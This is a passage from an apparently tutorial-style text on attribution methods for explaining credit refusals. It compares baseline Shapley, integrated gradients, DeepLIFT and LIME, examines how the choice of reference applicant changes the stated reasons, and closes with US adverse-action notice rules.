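Baseline Shapley and integrated gradients both satisfy completeness, give zero to unused features, treat interchangeable features alike, and don't depend on the features' units. For a sum of models, both give the sum of the models' attributions. Sundararajan and Najmi prove that, under some technical conditions, baseline Shapley is the only method that has all these properties and also satisfies *demand monotonicity*, while integrated gradients is the only one that has them and also satisfies *proportionality*. The choice between the methods depends on which of these two requirements suits the application.

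Demand monotonicity requires that if raising a feature never lowers the score, raising it never lowers that feature's attribution. Suppose a lender's score is the smaller of two ratings, one for income and one for savings, and the reference has 0 for both. An applicant rated 1 for income and 3 for savings scores 1. Integrated gradients attributes all of this score to income, while baseline Shapley divides it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues, who use the same function and numbers, call the preference between these answers "somewhat subjective". But if the income rating rises to 4, the score rises to 3, and integrated gradients attributes all of it to savings. Income's attribution falls from 1 to 0, violating demand monotonicity. Under baseline Shapley, it rises from 0.5 to 1.5.

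Under proportionality, if a model's output depends only on the sum of its features and the reference is zero, the attributions should be proportional to the feature values. Sundararajan and Najmi's example is the cube of x₁ + x₂, with an input of 5 and 1 and an output of 216. Suppose the features are thousands owed on a card and on a car, and the output is a penalty. Integrated gradients attributes 180 to the card and 36 to the car, or 36 per thousand owed on either. Baseline Shapley attributes 170 and 46, or 34 per thousand on the card and 46 per thousand on the car, although the penalty depends only on the total debt. Sundararajan and Najmi find the proportional answer "a bit more principled" here.

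Analysts often transform a feature before fitting a model, for instance by taking its logarithm or square, and this can change how integrated gradients divides the difference. If x₂² is the input in place of x₂, the function x₁ × x₂² becomes a plain product, and the integrated gradients shares change from 1/3 and 2/3 to 1/2 each. The model's scores are the same as before, but the straight line now runs through different inputs. The baseline Shapley shares don't change, because that method uses only the corners.

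However, the credit baseline Shapley assigns depends on how many columns the data has. If a second copy of x₂ enters the model as x₃ and the formula becomes x₁ × x₂ × x₃, each column gets 1/3, so the two copies together get 2/3, up from 1/2. Integrated gradients gives 2/3 whether x₂ fills one column or two. Credit files contain many near-copies, such as several counts of late payments over different periods. Nair and colleagues recommend changing closely related features together, as a single feature, which restores the 1/2 in this example.

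For loan refusals, baseline Shapley seems the better default. An applicant would reasonably object if a better income received a smaller attribution, and credit features rarely share a unit that would make adding them meaningful. The case for integrated gradients is stronger for images, because thousands of pixels share a unit and, as Sundararajan and Najmi note, the line from a black image to a photograph passes through dimmer versions of the photograph. Baseline Shapley would use images that mix black pixels with real ones. Such mixed inputs can be unrealistic for loan applicants too, as a later section discusses.

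### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT is a faster method that works through the internal parts of a neural network. A network consists of many small units, or neurons, each of which adds up its inputs and applies a simple function to the sum. DeepLIFT runs the network once on the reference and once on the input, and records how much each neuron's activity differs between the two. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) describes a feature's attribution as the effect of setting that feature to its reference value instead of its original one.

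Under the method's Rescale rule, Shrikumar and colleagues divide the change in a neuron's output by the change in its input, and use this ratio in place of the gradient used by other methods. They work backwards from the final output, multiplying the ratios along each connection. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), the first paper on the method, describes each neuron as receiving a share of the contribution of the neurons it feeds, in proportion to its part in their differences.

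Sundararajan and colleagues use a function that shows the advantage of this ratio over a plain gradient. The function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. With 0 as the reference and 2 as the input, the gradient at the input is zero, which suggests that x doesn't matter. The network computes the function as 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU is a common neuron function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The neuron's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, so the ratio is 1/2. Multiplying this by the difference of 2 in x gives an attribution of 1, which correctly matches the change in the function's value.

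The weakness is that the ratios depend on how somebody built the network. Sundararajan and colleagues write one function in two ways:

- ReLU( ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂) )
- ReLU( ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂) )

The two networks give the same output for every input. For the input (3, 1) and the reference (0, 0), DeepLIFT assigns 1.5 and −0.5 in the first network, and 2 and −1 in the second. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 in both. All these pairs sum to 1, so checking completeness would not reveal that DeepLIFT's results differ between the networks. A bank using DeepLIFT could give applicants different reasons after rebuilding its network, even if no applicant's score changed. Baseline Shapley avoids this because it uses only the scores.

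Sundararajan and Najmi point out that the Shapley formula loses this protection if we apply it layer by layer. If a network computes x₁ × x₂ × x₃ by multiplying the first two features and then multiplying the result by the third, the layer-by-layer method gives 1/4 to each of the first two features and 1/2 to the third. The formula gives 1/3 to each feature when we apply it to the whole function at once.

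### Why a local linear fit can fail

Another popular approach, LIME, makes small changes to the input, observes the model's outputs, and fits a linear formula to them. The formula's weights describe how the model behaves near the explained input. Nair and colleagues warn that multiplying these weights by the differences from a reference will not work when the declined and accepted applicants are far apart and a linear formula fits poorly between them.

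A very close fit around our declined applicant would give the sensitivities from the previous section: 2 points for a thousand of income, 4 for a percentage point of debt and 40 for a missed payment. Multiplying these by the differences from A gives −10, −40 and −80, a total of −130, which overstates the drop in score by 20 points. This excess is a product of two differences, so it shrinks quickly as the reference comes closer, and halving both differences would reduce it to 5.

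The error can be much worse where the model is flat. Suppose a lender's model stops counting missed payments after the third. For an applicant with six, one more or one fewer doesn't change the output, so a local fit gives missed payments a weight of zero. But they may still be the main reason for the refusal when the applicant is compared with a reference who has none. Sundararajan and colleagues object more generally that the samples are not guaranteed to reach beyond the flat region.

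The local sampling causes the fault, not the linear formula. KernelSHAP, a method by Lundberg and Lee, also uses a linear formula, but fits it to hybrids of the input and the reference, weighted according to the Shapley formula. The linear formula must also match the model exactly at the reference and at the input, which here means 610 at A and 500 at the applicant. Sarpong and Commey note that when every hybrid is included, the fitted coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. For the loan they would be −10, −30 and −70.

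### Decisions and tree models

The bank might prefer to divide the decision instead of the score, counting approval as 1 and refusal as 0. Of the eight inputs in the table, only A and the hybrid that differs from A just in income reach 600 points. Starting from A, the decision therefore changes as soon as either debt or missed payments changes, and each of the two changes first in half of the orders. Baseline Shapley gives −1/2 to debt, −1/2 to missed payments and nothing to income. The shares of debt and missed payments are equal here, although missed payments had more than twice debt's share of the score.

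Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found similar disagreements between the attributions they got from dividing a probability, its log-odds and the final decision. The most important feature could change, and so could the sign of an attribution. They conclude that no model has a unique Shapley explanation.

Integrated gradients can't divide the decision among the features. The decision changes only at the threshold, where it jumps, so the sensitivity is zero almost all the way along the line and the attributions don't account for the change. The same problem arises with decision trees. A tree sorts applicants by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether debt exceeds 35 percent, and gives everyone in the same final group the same score. Combining hundreds of trees makes the steps smaller, but the score is still flat between them. This rules out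 integrated gradients for a large class of credit models, whereas baseline Shapley still works because it needs only scores.

Nair and colleagues still have doubts about explaining such models. Two applicants on either side of a cut get different scores, and the gap doesn't shrink as the applicants get more similar. A debt of 35.1 percent could then receive the same large attribution as a debt of 60 percent. They argue that a lender cannot justify this to an applicant, and they make the same criticism of the common practice of sorting continuous features into bins. The attribution would still be correct for that model, so their objection is to using the model.

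### Cost and access

| Method | Work for one comparison | Access needed | Tree models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline Shapley, exact | 2ⁿ scores for n features | Scores | Yes |
| Baseline Shapley, sampled orders | About n scores per order | Scores | Yes |
| TreeSHAP | Grows with the number and size of the trees | The trees themselves | Only these |
| Integrated gradients | Usually 20 to 300 gradients | Gradients | No |
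| DeepLIFT | About one pass forward and one back | The network's neurons | No |
| LIME | One score per sampled input | Scores | Yes, but the fit is local |

Nair and colleagues put the practical limit for computing exact baseline Shapley values at about 20 features, as do Sarpong and Commey. A model's structure can raise that limit. If a model with 20 features is a sum of terms with two features each, Nair and colleagues' method treats each pair separately and needs 4 scores per pair, or 760 in all, instead of more than a million. TreeSHAP similarly uses a tree model's branches to find exact values without going through every combination of features.

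For larger models of other kinds, we can average over a random sample of orders. The result is right on average, but halving the typical error takes four times as many orders. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features if each pixel counts as one, so even a single order takes 10,000 runs of the network. Sundararajan and colleagues give this as one reason for preferring integrated gradients for deep networks. Integrated gradients needs more steps for very irregular networks, and Sundararajan's team used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system.

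Recent work does most of the computation in advance. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) study settings such as fraud detection, where an explanation has to be ready within milliseconds. They trained a second model, called an amortizer, to predict the attributions directly in a single pass per case. They used it for eight versions of the Shapley value, including the one with a fixed reference, and checked its output against slow KernelSHAP calculations on many samples. For a reference of all zeros, the two methods agreed on the most important feature about 90 percent of the time, averaged over their datasets and models.

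That may be good enough for an analyst who looks at several features at once. It is less suitable for a lender that has to tell an applicant the main reason for a refusal, since the quick and slow methods would give different main reasons in roughly one case in ten. Adding up the attributions would not reveal the mistake, because the amortizer always makes them sum to the right total. A lender with a small model can avoid the risk by calculating the exact values.

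## Choosing the reference

Even when the calculation is exact, its result depends on which applicant the bank picks for the comparison. Suppose the bank's records hold two more accepted applicants, C and E. C has missed two payments, like the declined applicant, but has a higher income and spends a smaller share of it on debt. E is an excellent customer with a high income and little debt. The table gives the baseline Shapley values for the same refusal against each of these references and against a file with every value set to zero.

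| Reference | Income, debt percentage, missed payments | Score | Share of income | Share of debt | Share of missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45, 30, 0 | 610 | −10 | −30 | −70 |
| C | 70, 20, 2 | 640 | −60 | −80 | 0 |
| E | 90, 10, 0 | 740 | −100 | −90 | −50 |
| All zeros | 0, 0, 0 | 580 | +80 | −120 | −40 |

The main reason for the refusal is missed payments when the reference is A, debt when it is C and income when it is E, although the applicant, the model and the method are the same in every row. Each row adds up to the correct difference in scores, so completeness doesn't help to choose between them. When the reference is the file of zeros, income counts in the applicant's favour. The bank would also decline that file, which scores 580 points, so the attributions break down the difference between two scores that both lead to refusal.

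The effect also occurs with real data. *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (2021) tested different baselines with four attribution methods on tabular data. It found that the choice could have a "dramatic impact" on the quality of the attributions and concluded that some baselines may not suit such data. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), whose experiments include a credit approval dataset, warns that without strong additional knowledge, nobody can know in advance whether an attribution method will work for a task. When an application is refused, part of that knowledge is which alternative the applicant has in mind.

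### What people compare an event with

In *Norm Theory*, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller (1986; not the Miller of the earlier sections) proposed that people often judge an event against alternatives that the event itself brings to mind, and not only against expectations they already had. These alternatives, some remembered and others imagined, together make up the event's norm. They share some of the event's features, called immutable, and differ from it in others, called mutable.

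Several experiments tested which features people treat as mutable. In one, participants read about Mr Jones, who died when a truck ran a red light and hit his car. In one version he had left work at the usual time but taken an unusual route, and in the other he had left early and taken his usual route. They then completed the sentence "If only ...". Of the answers that mentioned time or route, over 80 percent changed the unusual detail back to the normal one. In a card game study, most participants reversed the result by strengthening the losing hand instead of weakening the winning one.

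The distance between the input and the reference also matters. In one survey question, two travellers reach the airport half an hour late for different flights, and one learns that his plane was delayed and left only five minutes ago. Of 138 respondents, 96 percent thought he would be more upset than the other man, although both had expected to miss their planes and both did. By analogy, an applicant refused with 590 points can picture approval more easily than one refused with 500.

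On this theory, someone who asks why an event happened is comparing it with a more normal alternative, so people with different norms can want different causes for the same event. Kahneman and Miller use an example from the legal philosophers Hart and Honoré, in which a man with a stomach ulcer gets indigestion after eating parsnips. His wife blames the parsnips, because on other days he has the ulcer but no indigestion. His doctor blames the ulcer, because other patients can eat parsnips. A declined loan applicant who remembers last year's approval is like the wife, and a loan officer who sees hundreds of files is like the doctor. The officer will naturally compare the applicant with other customers, which may not be the comparison the applicant wants.

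Kahneman and Miller suggest that people prefer comparisons with others who resemble them in causes rather than outcomes. For example, a student would rather know how a peer who worked equally hard did in the exam than how hard a peer with the same grade worked. This favours choosing a reference person who matches the applicant in some respects, but the support is thin, since they describe the hypothesis as "apparently untested". The match also has to be partial, because anyone who matched the declined applicant in every feature of the model would get the same score and be declined too.

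Norm theory describes how people naturally think, and that way of thinking can be unfair. Kahneman and Miller use the theory to explain why observers blame victims of violence. Observers focus on the victim, so they easily imagine the victim acting differently but take the attacker's actions as given. Comparing two loan files is slanted in the same way, because it varies the applicants' details and takes the bank's formula and threshold as given.

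### Zeros, averages and excellent customers

Comparing an applicant with a file of zeros shows how the applicant's score differs from that of an empty file. Zeros need no data, are the same for everybody, and are the default in many programs. They work where zero means that something is absent. In the loan model, however, a file of zeros combines the worst possible income with the best possible debt. Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020) also point out in *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* that a feature whose value is already zero can get no share of the score difference, so an applicant with a spotless record would get no credit for it. Zero is even less suitable for categories, because if a bank numbers four regions from 0 to 3, zero stands for one of the regions.

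A zero baseline can still do well in benchmarks. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested their eight versions of the Shapley value on five risk datasets, including credit data. One test removes features in the order an explanation ranks them and measures how quickly the model becomes uncertain. The zero baseline did best on this test, while the mean baseline did poorly on measures of stability and selectivity. No version was best on every measure. This kind of benchmark tests whether the attributions track the model, which they can do even when they are based on a comparison no applicant would ask for.

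An average file suits the question "Why does this applicant score differently from the average one?" It reflects the bank's customers, and its values are rarely extreme. But the average of many people may resemble none of them. Suppose that all of a bank's applicants earn 50 thousand, that half spend 10 percent of it on debt and have missed no payments, and that the other half spend 50 percent and have missed four. The first group scores 660 and the second 380, an average of 520. The average file, with 30 percent and two missed payments, scores 560, and no applicant has it. If we compare our declined applicant with this file, the missed payments have no share in the difference. If we compare the applicant with each group separately, the missed payments have a share of −50 against the first group and +90 against the second.

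Taking medians avoids most fractional values, but the combination can still be fictitious. The medians of A, C and E are an income of 70 thousand, a debt percentage of 20 and no missed payments. None of the three applicants has this combination. It scores 680, and when it is the reference, each of the declined applicant's three features gets −60, so the three different main reasons are now tied. An average or median over all applicants also doesn't guarantee a particular outcome, and a bank that refuses most applicants will probably refuse the average one too.

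If the reference is an excellent customer such as E, the bank explains what separates the applicant from its best customers. E was clearly accepted, and the bank can use the same file in every letter, which makes the letters comparable. Hardly any declined applicant will do better than E on any feature, so few attributions will have a confusing positive sign. But E is far above what the bank requires, so the comparison has to account for 240 points when the applicant was only 100 short. Income then appears as the main reason, although the bank would approve someone who earned the same 40 thousand, spent 30 percent on debt and had missed no payments.

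*A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) describes this as a general bias, in which a constant baseline can overstate the features furthest from it and understate important ones close to it. It offers, as one remedy, a baseline that differs from the input by the same amount in every feature. This remedy makes little sense for a loan file, where the features have different units. Subtracting 5 from each of the declined applicant's values would give an income of 35 thousand, a debt percentage of 35 and minus three missed payments. A larger difference also ought to count for more in a comparison. If an income gap of 50 thousand dominates the explanation for no good reason, the bank should look for a reference whose income is closer.

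### The nearest, a matched and a typical applicant

The nearest accepted applicant is a natural choice for someone who asks, "Who was most like me and still got the loan?" The file is real, and the differences are usually few or small enough to list. But to find it, the bank has to decide how to weigh a difference in one feature against a difference in another. Suppose it measures income in thousands, debt in percentage points and missed payments by number, then adds up the differences. Applicant B from the earlier sections, with an income of 50 thousand, a debt percentage of 20 and two missed payments, is 10 + 20 + 0 = 30 units from the declined applicant. A is 5 + 10 + 2 = 17 units away, so A is nearer.

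If the bank instead counts each missed payment as 10 units, A is 35 units away and B is nearer. Missed payments, which were the main reason with a share of −70, then have no share, while debt goes from −30 to −80. Neither scale is obviously wrong. Choosing the scale is therefore the important decision, even though a nearest-neighbour rule can look automatic. The nearest file may also be an unusual one that the model happened to approve, and it can change whenever the bank adds a customer.

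With matching, the bank openly chooses which features to hold fixed, such as loan amount or payment record. It picks an accepted person who shares those features with the applicant and explains why the two results differed. This fits Lipton's idea of holding shared features fixed, and we would expect people to want it if Kahneman and Miller's hypothesis is right. But every matched feature drops out of the explanation, as missed payments do when the applicant is compared with C. A single real person also has incidental features that can enter the explanation, and a bank can't normally show one customer's finances to another.

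A prototype is a file chosen to represent many others, and it suits the question "How do I differ from a typical accepted customer?" One way to find it is to take the accepted applicant with the smallest total distance to all the other accepted applicants. Unlike an average, this applicant has a real combination of values, and is unlikely to be an unusual customer. Among A, C and E, the prototype is C on either of the two scales above. But C has missed two payments, while A and E have missed none. Missed payments matter most in the comparison with A, and the declined applicant would learn nothing about them from a comparison with C. If accepted customers come in several types, the bank needs several prototypes.

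### Whether a neutral reference exists

Some researchers hope to avoid this choice by finding a reference that favours neither outcome. Izzo and colleagues use an input whose output is exactly at the decision threshold. They argue that this input represents missing information, because a model's output informs a decision by being above or below the threshold. This has a practical advantage for explaining a refusal, since the attributions add up to the number of points the applicant was short (100 in the loan model), without including any margin above the threshold.

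Many files score exactly 600, however. B is one of them. If the reference is the applicant's own file with the income raised to 90 thousand, the whole shortfall belongs to income. If it is the same file with the debt percentage cut to 15 instead, the whole shortfall belongs to debt. Izzo and colleagues acknowledge that there are infinitely many such inputs and narrow them down with a rule they call fairness, which gives every feature the same rank:

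1. Order the values of each feature among the applicants from worst to best for the score.
2. Take the value at the same percentile of every feature, starting with the worst.
3. Raise the percentile until the model's output reaches the threshold.

Suppose the values at the 55th percentile are an income of 52 thousand, a debt percentage of 28 and one missed payment. This file scores 580 + 104 − 56 − 28 = 600. The declined applicant's shares relative to this reference are −24 for income, −42 for debt and −34 for missed payments. Izzo and colleagues prove that such a reference exists for a one-layer network if the features are continuous and the network's function is continuous and never changes direction. The output is lowest at the bottom percentile and highest at the top, so it must cross the threshold in between. Missed payments come in whole numbers, so in a real portfolio the score could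 jump over the threshold.

Izzo and colleagues tested the neutral baseline on synthetic data and on records of credit card clients, with the threshold at a default probability of 0.5. It was the only baseline with which the model's confidence always fell steadily to zero as they removed features. This is largely a consequence of the design, since the model's output is by definition at the threshold once every feature has its neutral value. In a more independent test, they replaced the highest-ranked features with averages, retrained the model and measured how much its performance fell. The neutral baseline did best on the credit card data, and averaging over many references did best on the synthetic data. They conclude that the two methods rank features about equally well. The computation their search needs grows exponentially with the number of layers in the network.

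Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, go further and say that a baseline lies on the decision boundary "by definition". Their procedure samples points on the boundary and picks the best one for each input by a set criterion. They want the sign of an attribution to have a fixed meaning. For example, if a model separates healthy people from Alzheimer's patients, a positive attribution for the volume of the hippocampus, a part of the brain, should mean that a larger volume points towards health. Their experiments use only synthetic data. They also cite earlier work reporting that baselines for which a network gives an equally neutral output can lead to very different attributions.

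Merrick and Taly reject the search for a neutral reference. They want the person who receives the explanation to choose the references deliberately.

Both sides are partly right. A reference can be neutral towards the decision, with a score exactly at the threshold, but it can't also be neutral towards the features, because somebody has to choose which income and debt percentage make up those 600 points. Giving every feature the same rank is reasonable, but the ranks depend on who applies. A bank with richer customers would get a different neutral file for the same model, and changing the threshold would also change the file. A neutral reference is a sensible default when an applicant hasn't specified a comparison, as long as the bank explains how it arrived at the file.

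### Averaging over many references

A bank can also use a set of references, called a reference distribution. Merrick and Taly prove that the Shapley values for a distribution are the average of the values for its members, weighted by how often each member occurs. This follows because the Shapley values for a sum of games are the sums of the values for each game. Averaging the results for A, C and E gives −56.7 for income, −66.7 for debt and −40 for missed payments. They add up to −163.3, the difference between 500 and the three references' average score.

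The example of a removal company shows how much the weights matter. A model recommends hiring only men who are good at lifting, so being a man and lifting well are equally necessary. A male applicant who lifts well gets the top score of 1. Of the reference applicants, 10 percent are women who lift badly, 40 percent are men who lift badly, and 50 percent are men who lift well.

- Compared with the women, being male and lifting well each get 1/2.
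- Compared with the men who lift badly, lifting well gets the whole 1.
- Compared with the men who lift well, there is nothing to divide.

The weighted average is 0.05 for being male and 0.45 for lifting well. The model never hires a woman, but a reader would think from these numbers that sex hardly matters to it. Sex gets a small share because 90 percent of the references are men. If all four combinations of sex and lifting ability have equal weight, each feature gets 0.375.

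Equal weights don't solve the problem in general. Merrick and Taly also studied a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. When they drew each reference value at random from its full range, capital gains made up almost the whole explanation for one person, with a share of −0.79. That person had no capital gains, like over 90 percent of the people in the data. A random draw almost never gives exactly zero, so the person was being compared with people who had capital gains, who are rare in the data.

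An average can also hide strong effects that point in opposite directions. Merrick and Taly explained a model's prediction of 210 bicycle rentals in one hour, and the hour of the day got an average share of only 3. Yet the hour had the largest share of any feature in over 60 percent of the individual comparisons. Some references were from busier hours and others from quieter ones, so the shares cancelled out. In the loan example, debt has the largest average share, although it ranks first only in the comparison with C. E also affects the average more than the other references do, because it is 240 points away from the applicant, compared with 110 for A.

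To keep such patterns visible, Merrick and Taly calculated the attributions for each reference separately, then grouped references with similar attributions. These are some of their results for a well-educated person who had a surprisingly low chance of a high income, according to the earnings model.

| References | Proportion | Average prediction | Education | Marital status | Capital gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
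| All | 100% | 0.24 | −0.01 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| Group 1 | 10.2% | 0.67 | −0.15 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| Group 2 | 55.3% | 0.04 | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Group 3 | 4.4% | 0.99 | −0.06 | −0.12 | −0.70 |
| Group 4 | 28.0% | 0.31 | +0.08 | −0.21 | 0.00 |
| Group 5 | 2.1% | 0.67 | −0.47 | −0.14 | +0.01 |

Education helps the person against group 4 and is the main disadvantage against group 5, but it seems irrelevant over the whole population. Group 2, which makes up more than half of the references, consists of people much like the one in question, who do little except pull the averages towards zero. A bank could group its accepted customers in the same way and tell the declined applicant about two or three groups. It would still have to choose how many groups to form and which to mention.

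The number of references matters too, because a small random sample gives an unreliable average. Merrick and Taly attach a margin of error of 1.96 × s/√N, where s is the standard deviation of a feature's shares across N references. With 100 references, the margin of error put the share for the hour between −36 and 15, so its sign was unknown. With the full test set, the range was 0 to 5.1. The official KernelSHAP program at that time warned users who supplied more than 100 references. The margin measures only the error from random sampling, so it can be small even when the references are unsuitable.

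### References in scientific models

In models of physical systems, the reference may be an entire field of values. Stiller, Czaja and colleagues (2026) explain neural operators in *OperatorSHAP*. These networks take in a function, such as the temperature at every point of a surface, and predict another, such as the temperatures some time later. The method compares the prediction at one chosen point with the prediction there for a baseline function, and divides the difference among regions of the input. They mention zero as a baseline where it applies, and note that people use others.

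Whether zero is a suitable reference depends on the quantity. Zero airflow means still air, but zero degrees Celsius is just one temperature among others. A climatologist could use either the long-term July average or last July as the reference, but would be explaining a different anomaly in each case. According to Morasso and colleagues, a geoscience study by Mamalakis and colleagues compared several baselines taken from data and got different attributions from each.

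Stiller and colleagues note that their calculation doesn't have to respect the physical conditions at the edges of the region, because it explains the network and not the physical equation. That is correct for a researcher who wants to inspect the network, but someone who wants to know why a storm developed here this week and not last week needs a reference that could have occurred.

### Criteria for a choice

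The reference for a refused application should be one that the model approves. An applicant who asks why the bank declined rather than approved them learns little from a comparison with another refusal. Merrick and Taly give the example of grading software that awards a B+. To explain that grade, one should compare the submission with those that got an A−, the next grade up, rather than with the whole pool. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues list Shapley values with references selected by the model's output as a separate type, which they describe as a blend of attribution and contrastive logic. Requiring an approved reference excludes the file of zeros, and also the average over all applicants whenever that average falls below the threshold.

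The reference should also be a plausible case. A model learns from real files, so its score for an impossible one is unreliable, and an applicant can't make sense of a comparison with someone who couldn't exist. Blank images and neutral prompts, the usual references for image and language models, have the same problem.

Third, the reference must be comparable in whatever the asker takes as given. Someone who applied for a small car loan doesn't want a comparison with accepted mortgage applications. Whether the payment record must also be comparable depends on the question. An applicant who says "I know I missed two payments, but so do other people you lend to" takes the record as given and needs B or C. An applicant who wants to know how much the missed payments hurt needs A, who has missed none. If the applicant doesn't say, the bank has to guess. Norm theory suggests that people hold their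 ordinary circumstances fixed and question whatever was unusual. For somebody with a long clean record, that would be the missed payments.

Finally, the bank should choose the reference before seeing the attributions. A, C and E all had the other outcome and are all plausible, so a bank that calculated all three comparisons could choose the one that gave the main reason it preferred. Kahneman and Miller found that people form their comparisons after the event, but the bank can still fix a rule in advance and let the applicant's file determine the reference. The rule has to specify the distance scale, the features to match and the date of the records, since each can change the result.

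More than one reference can meet all four criteria. On either of the scales used earlier, B is the nearest accepted applicant with the same number of missed payments as the applicant, and A is the nearest with none. If the bank can't tell which comparison the applicant wants, it can explain that the decision was mostly due to debt compared with B and mostly due to missed payments compared with A. US credit rules specify some references, which narrows the choice for lenders there.

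An explanation has to state which reference it uses. Sarpong and Commey list the reference among ten items that every report of attributions should include. If there are several references, the report should also give their distribution and the number of samples. Their example entry for a credit-risk study specifies 1,000 references drawn from the training data, which is enough for another researcher to repeat the calculation. But training data for a credit model normally includes people who defaulted, so the attributions explain why an applicant's risk differs from the average rather than why the bank refused this applicant and accepted others.

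## Explaining a loan rejection against accepted applicants

Nair and colleagues tried their method on a model like one a bank might use to decide credit card applications. They compared each declined applicant with a constructed applicant whom the model would approve. US credit rules describe two other comparisons, both with groups of real applicants. Changing the comparison can change the main reason a bank gives for a refusal.

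### A simulated credit card lender

Nair and colleagues simulated the records of 50,000 customers. Each record contained ten predictors from the customer's application and whether the customer defaulted within 18 months. The researchers took the spread of values for each predictor from credit bureau data, but they invented both the correlations between predictors and the way predictors affect default. The example therefore shows how the calculation works but is not evidence of why real banks reject applicants.

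The ten predictors measure only five different things:

- **Credit age:** the number of months since the customer's first credit product.
- **Balance:** the average card debt over the last 12 months, and the total debt.
- **Utilization:** the percentage of all accounts, and of cards alone, on which the customer has used more than half of the available credit.
- **Late payments:** two counts of overdue accounts, and the total amount overdue.
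- **Inquiries:** the number of times lenders asked for the customer's credit history in the last 12 months, and the number of times card lenders did so in the last 24. Lenders make these inquiries when somebody applies for credit.

Experts expected six of the ten features to move the risk of default in only one direction. A longer credit age should never raise the risk, and more late payments or inquiries should never lower it. Nair and colleagues built these conditions into a neural network, making it a monotone network. Without them, an explanation could give too few late payments as a reason for rejecting an applicant. On new data, the monotone network ranked a customer who defaulted as riskier than one who didn't 79.7 percent of the time, compared with 78.7 percent for an unconstrained network. The difference may be chance, but the constraint did no visible harm to the ranking.

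The imaginary bank declines anyone whose probability of default is above 25 percent. Nair and colleagues used the 75th percentile of each predictor as the reference, which gives a file with a long credit age, no late payments and no inquiries. Its probability of default is 1.6 percent, compared with 29.4 percent for the first declined applicant. The attributions are baseline Shapley values in log-odds, so a positive number means higher risk.

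| Predictor | Reference | First applicant | Attribution | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit age (standardized, sign reversed) | −0.733 | 0.886 | 1.928 | 59.5% |
| Inquiries, 12 months | 0 | 3 | 1.010 | 31.2% |
| Card inquiries, 24 months | 0 | 4 | 0.186 | 5.7% |
| Average card balance (standardized) | −0.006 | 0.674 | 0.112 | 3.5% |
| Utilization (two predictors) | 0.518 and 0.501 | 0.531 and 0.577 | 0.013 | 0.4% |
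| Total balance (standardized) | −0.001 | 0.562 | −0.008 | −0.2% |
| Late payments (three predictors) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Credit age has the largest share because the two files differ greatly on it and the model relies on it more than on any other predictor. The inquiries are harder to interpret. The applicant differs from the reference by four card inquiries over 24 months and by three inquiries over 12 months, yet the smaller difference gets more than five times the share. Nair and colleagues suspect this is partly an artifact. The two counts are highly correlated, so the network could fit the data about equally well by relying on either.

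They therefore repeated the calculation, treating each set of correlated predictors as a single feature. Credit age now gets 59.4 percent, inquiries 36.2 percent, balance 3.9 percent and utilization 0.5 percent. The main reason for the rejection is the applicant's short credit history, followed by recent inquiries.

Grouping matters more for the second applicant, who has a default probability of 85.8 percent and several overdue accounts. Before grouping, the four largest shares are 31.3, 28.9, 26.5 and 16.6 percent. Three of these are for late payments, so a letter with four reasons would list late payments three times. After grouping, late payments get 75.7 percent and credit age 30.2 percent.

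These two shares add up to more than 100 percent because balance has a share of −5.5 percent. This applicant owes far more in total than the reference does, and the model counts that in the applicant's favour. Nair and colleagues had not required the model's predicted risk to rise with debt. A bank could leave balance out of the letter, since it isn't a reason for the refusal, but anyone who saw the full list might conclude that borrowing more would help.

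### How much of the gap concerns the refusal

In log-odds, the threshold of 25 percent is ln(0.25/0.75) = −1.10. The first applicant is at −0.88 and the reference is at −4.12. The explanation therefore divides a gap of 3.24, although the applicant missed approval by only 0.22. That is about 7 percent of the gap. The other 93 percent lies between the threshold and the reference, where the bank approves everyone. (In probability, the applicant was 4.4 percentage points over the threshold, out of a gap of 27.8 points, or about 16 percent.)

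Another reference could easily reverse the order of the reasons. The three inquiries have a total attribution of 1.01, or about 0.34 each if they count equally, which is a reasonable approximation because Nair and colleagues found this predictor's effect to be mostly linear. One fewer inquiry would then have lowered the log-odds by more than the 0.22 the applicant needed, so the bank would probably have approved someone with the same short credit history and two inquiries. Compared with that person, the applicant's credit age has an attribution of zero, and inquiries are the only reason for the refusal.

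The 59.5 percent for credit age correctly describes the difference between this applicant and a very safe customer. But an applicant who reads it in a letter will probably take it as a share of the reason for the refusal, which the calculation doesn't support.

Nair and colleagues discuss several references without recommending one. They report that lenders commonly set every predictor to its best value or close to it, but they themselves consider a percentile such as the median more reasonable. They write that, from the applicant's point of view, the best reference is the nearest point at which the model would approve the loan. However, they caution that the decision boundary is itself estimated from data, and that a reference that differs between applicants may be hard to explain to many customers. Their own example uses a reference less extreme than the best possible value for every predictor,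 and they don't test whether using one of the other references would change the main reasons for rejection.

### What a US lender must tell the applicant

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles declined applicants in the US to the reasons for the decision. Regulation B, which contains the detailed rules, applies to an "adverse action", which includes refusing credit on roughly the terms requested, closing an account or worsening its terms, and refusing to raise a credit limit. The lender has 30 days after an application is complete to notify the applicant of its decision. An adverse action notice must include either the specific reasons or a statement that the applicant may ask for them.

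The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is now responsible for the regulation. According to its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, the lender must disclose the principal reasons, and more than four are unlikely to help. The reasons must describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the notice must include "age of automobile", even if the connection with repaying a loan is unclear.

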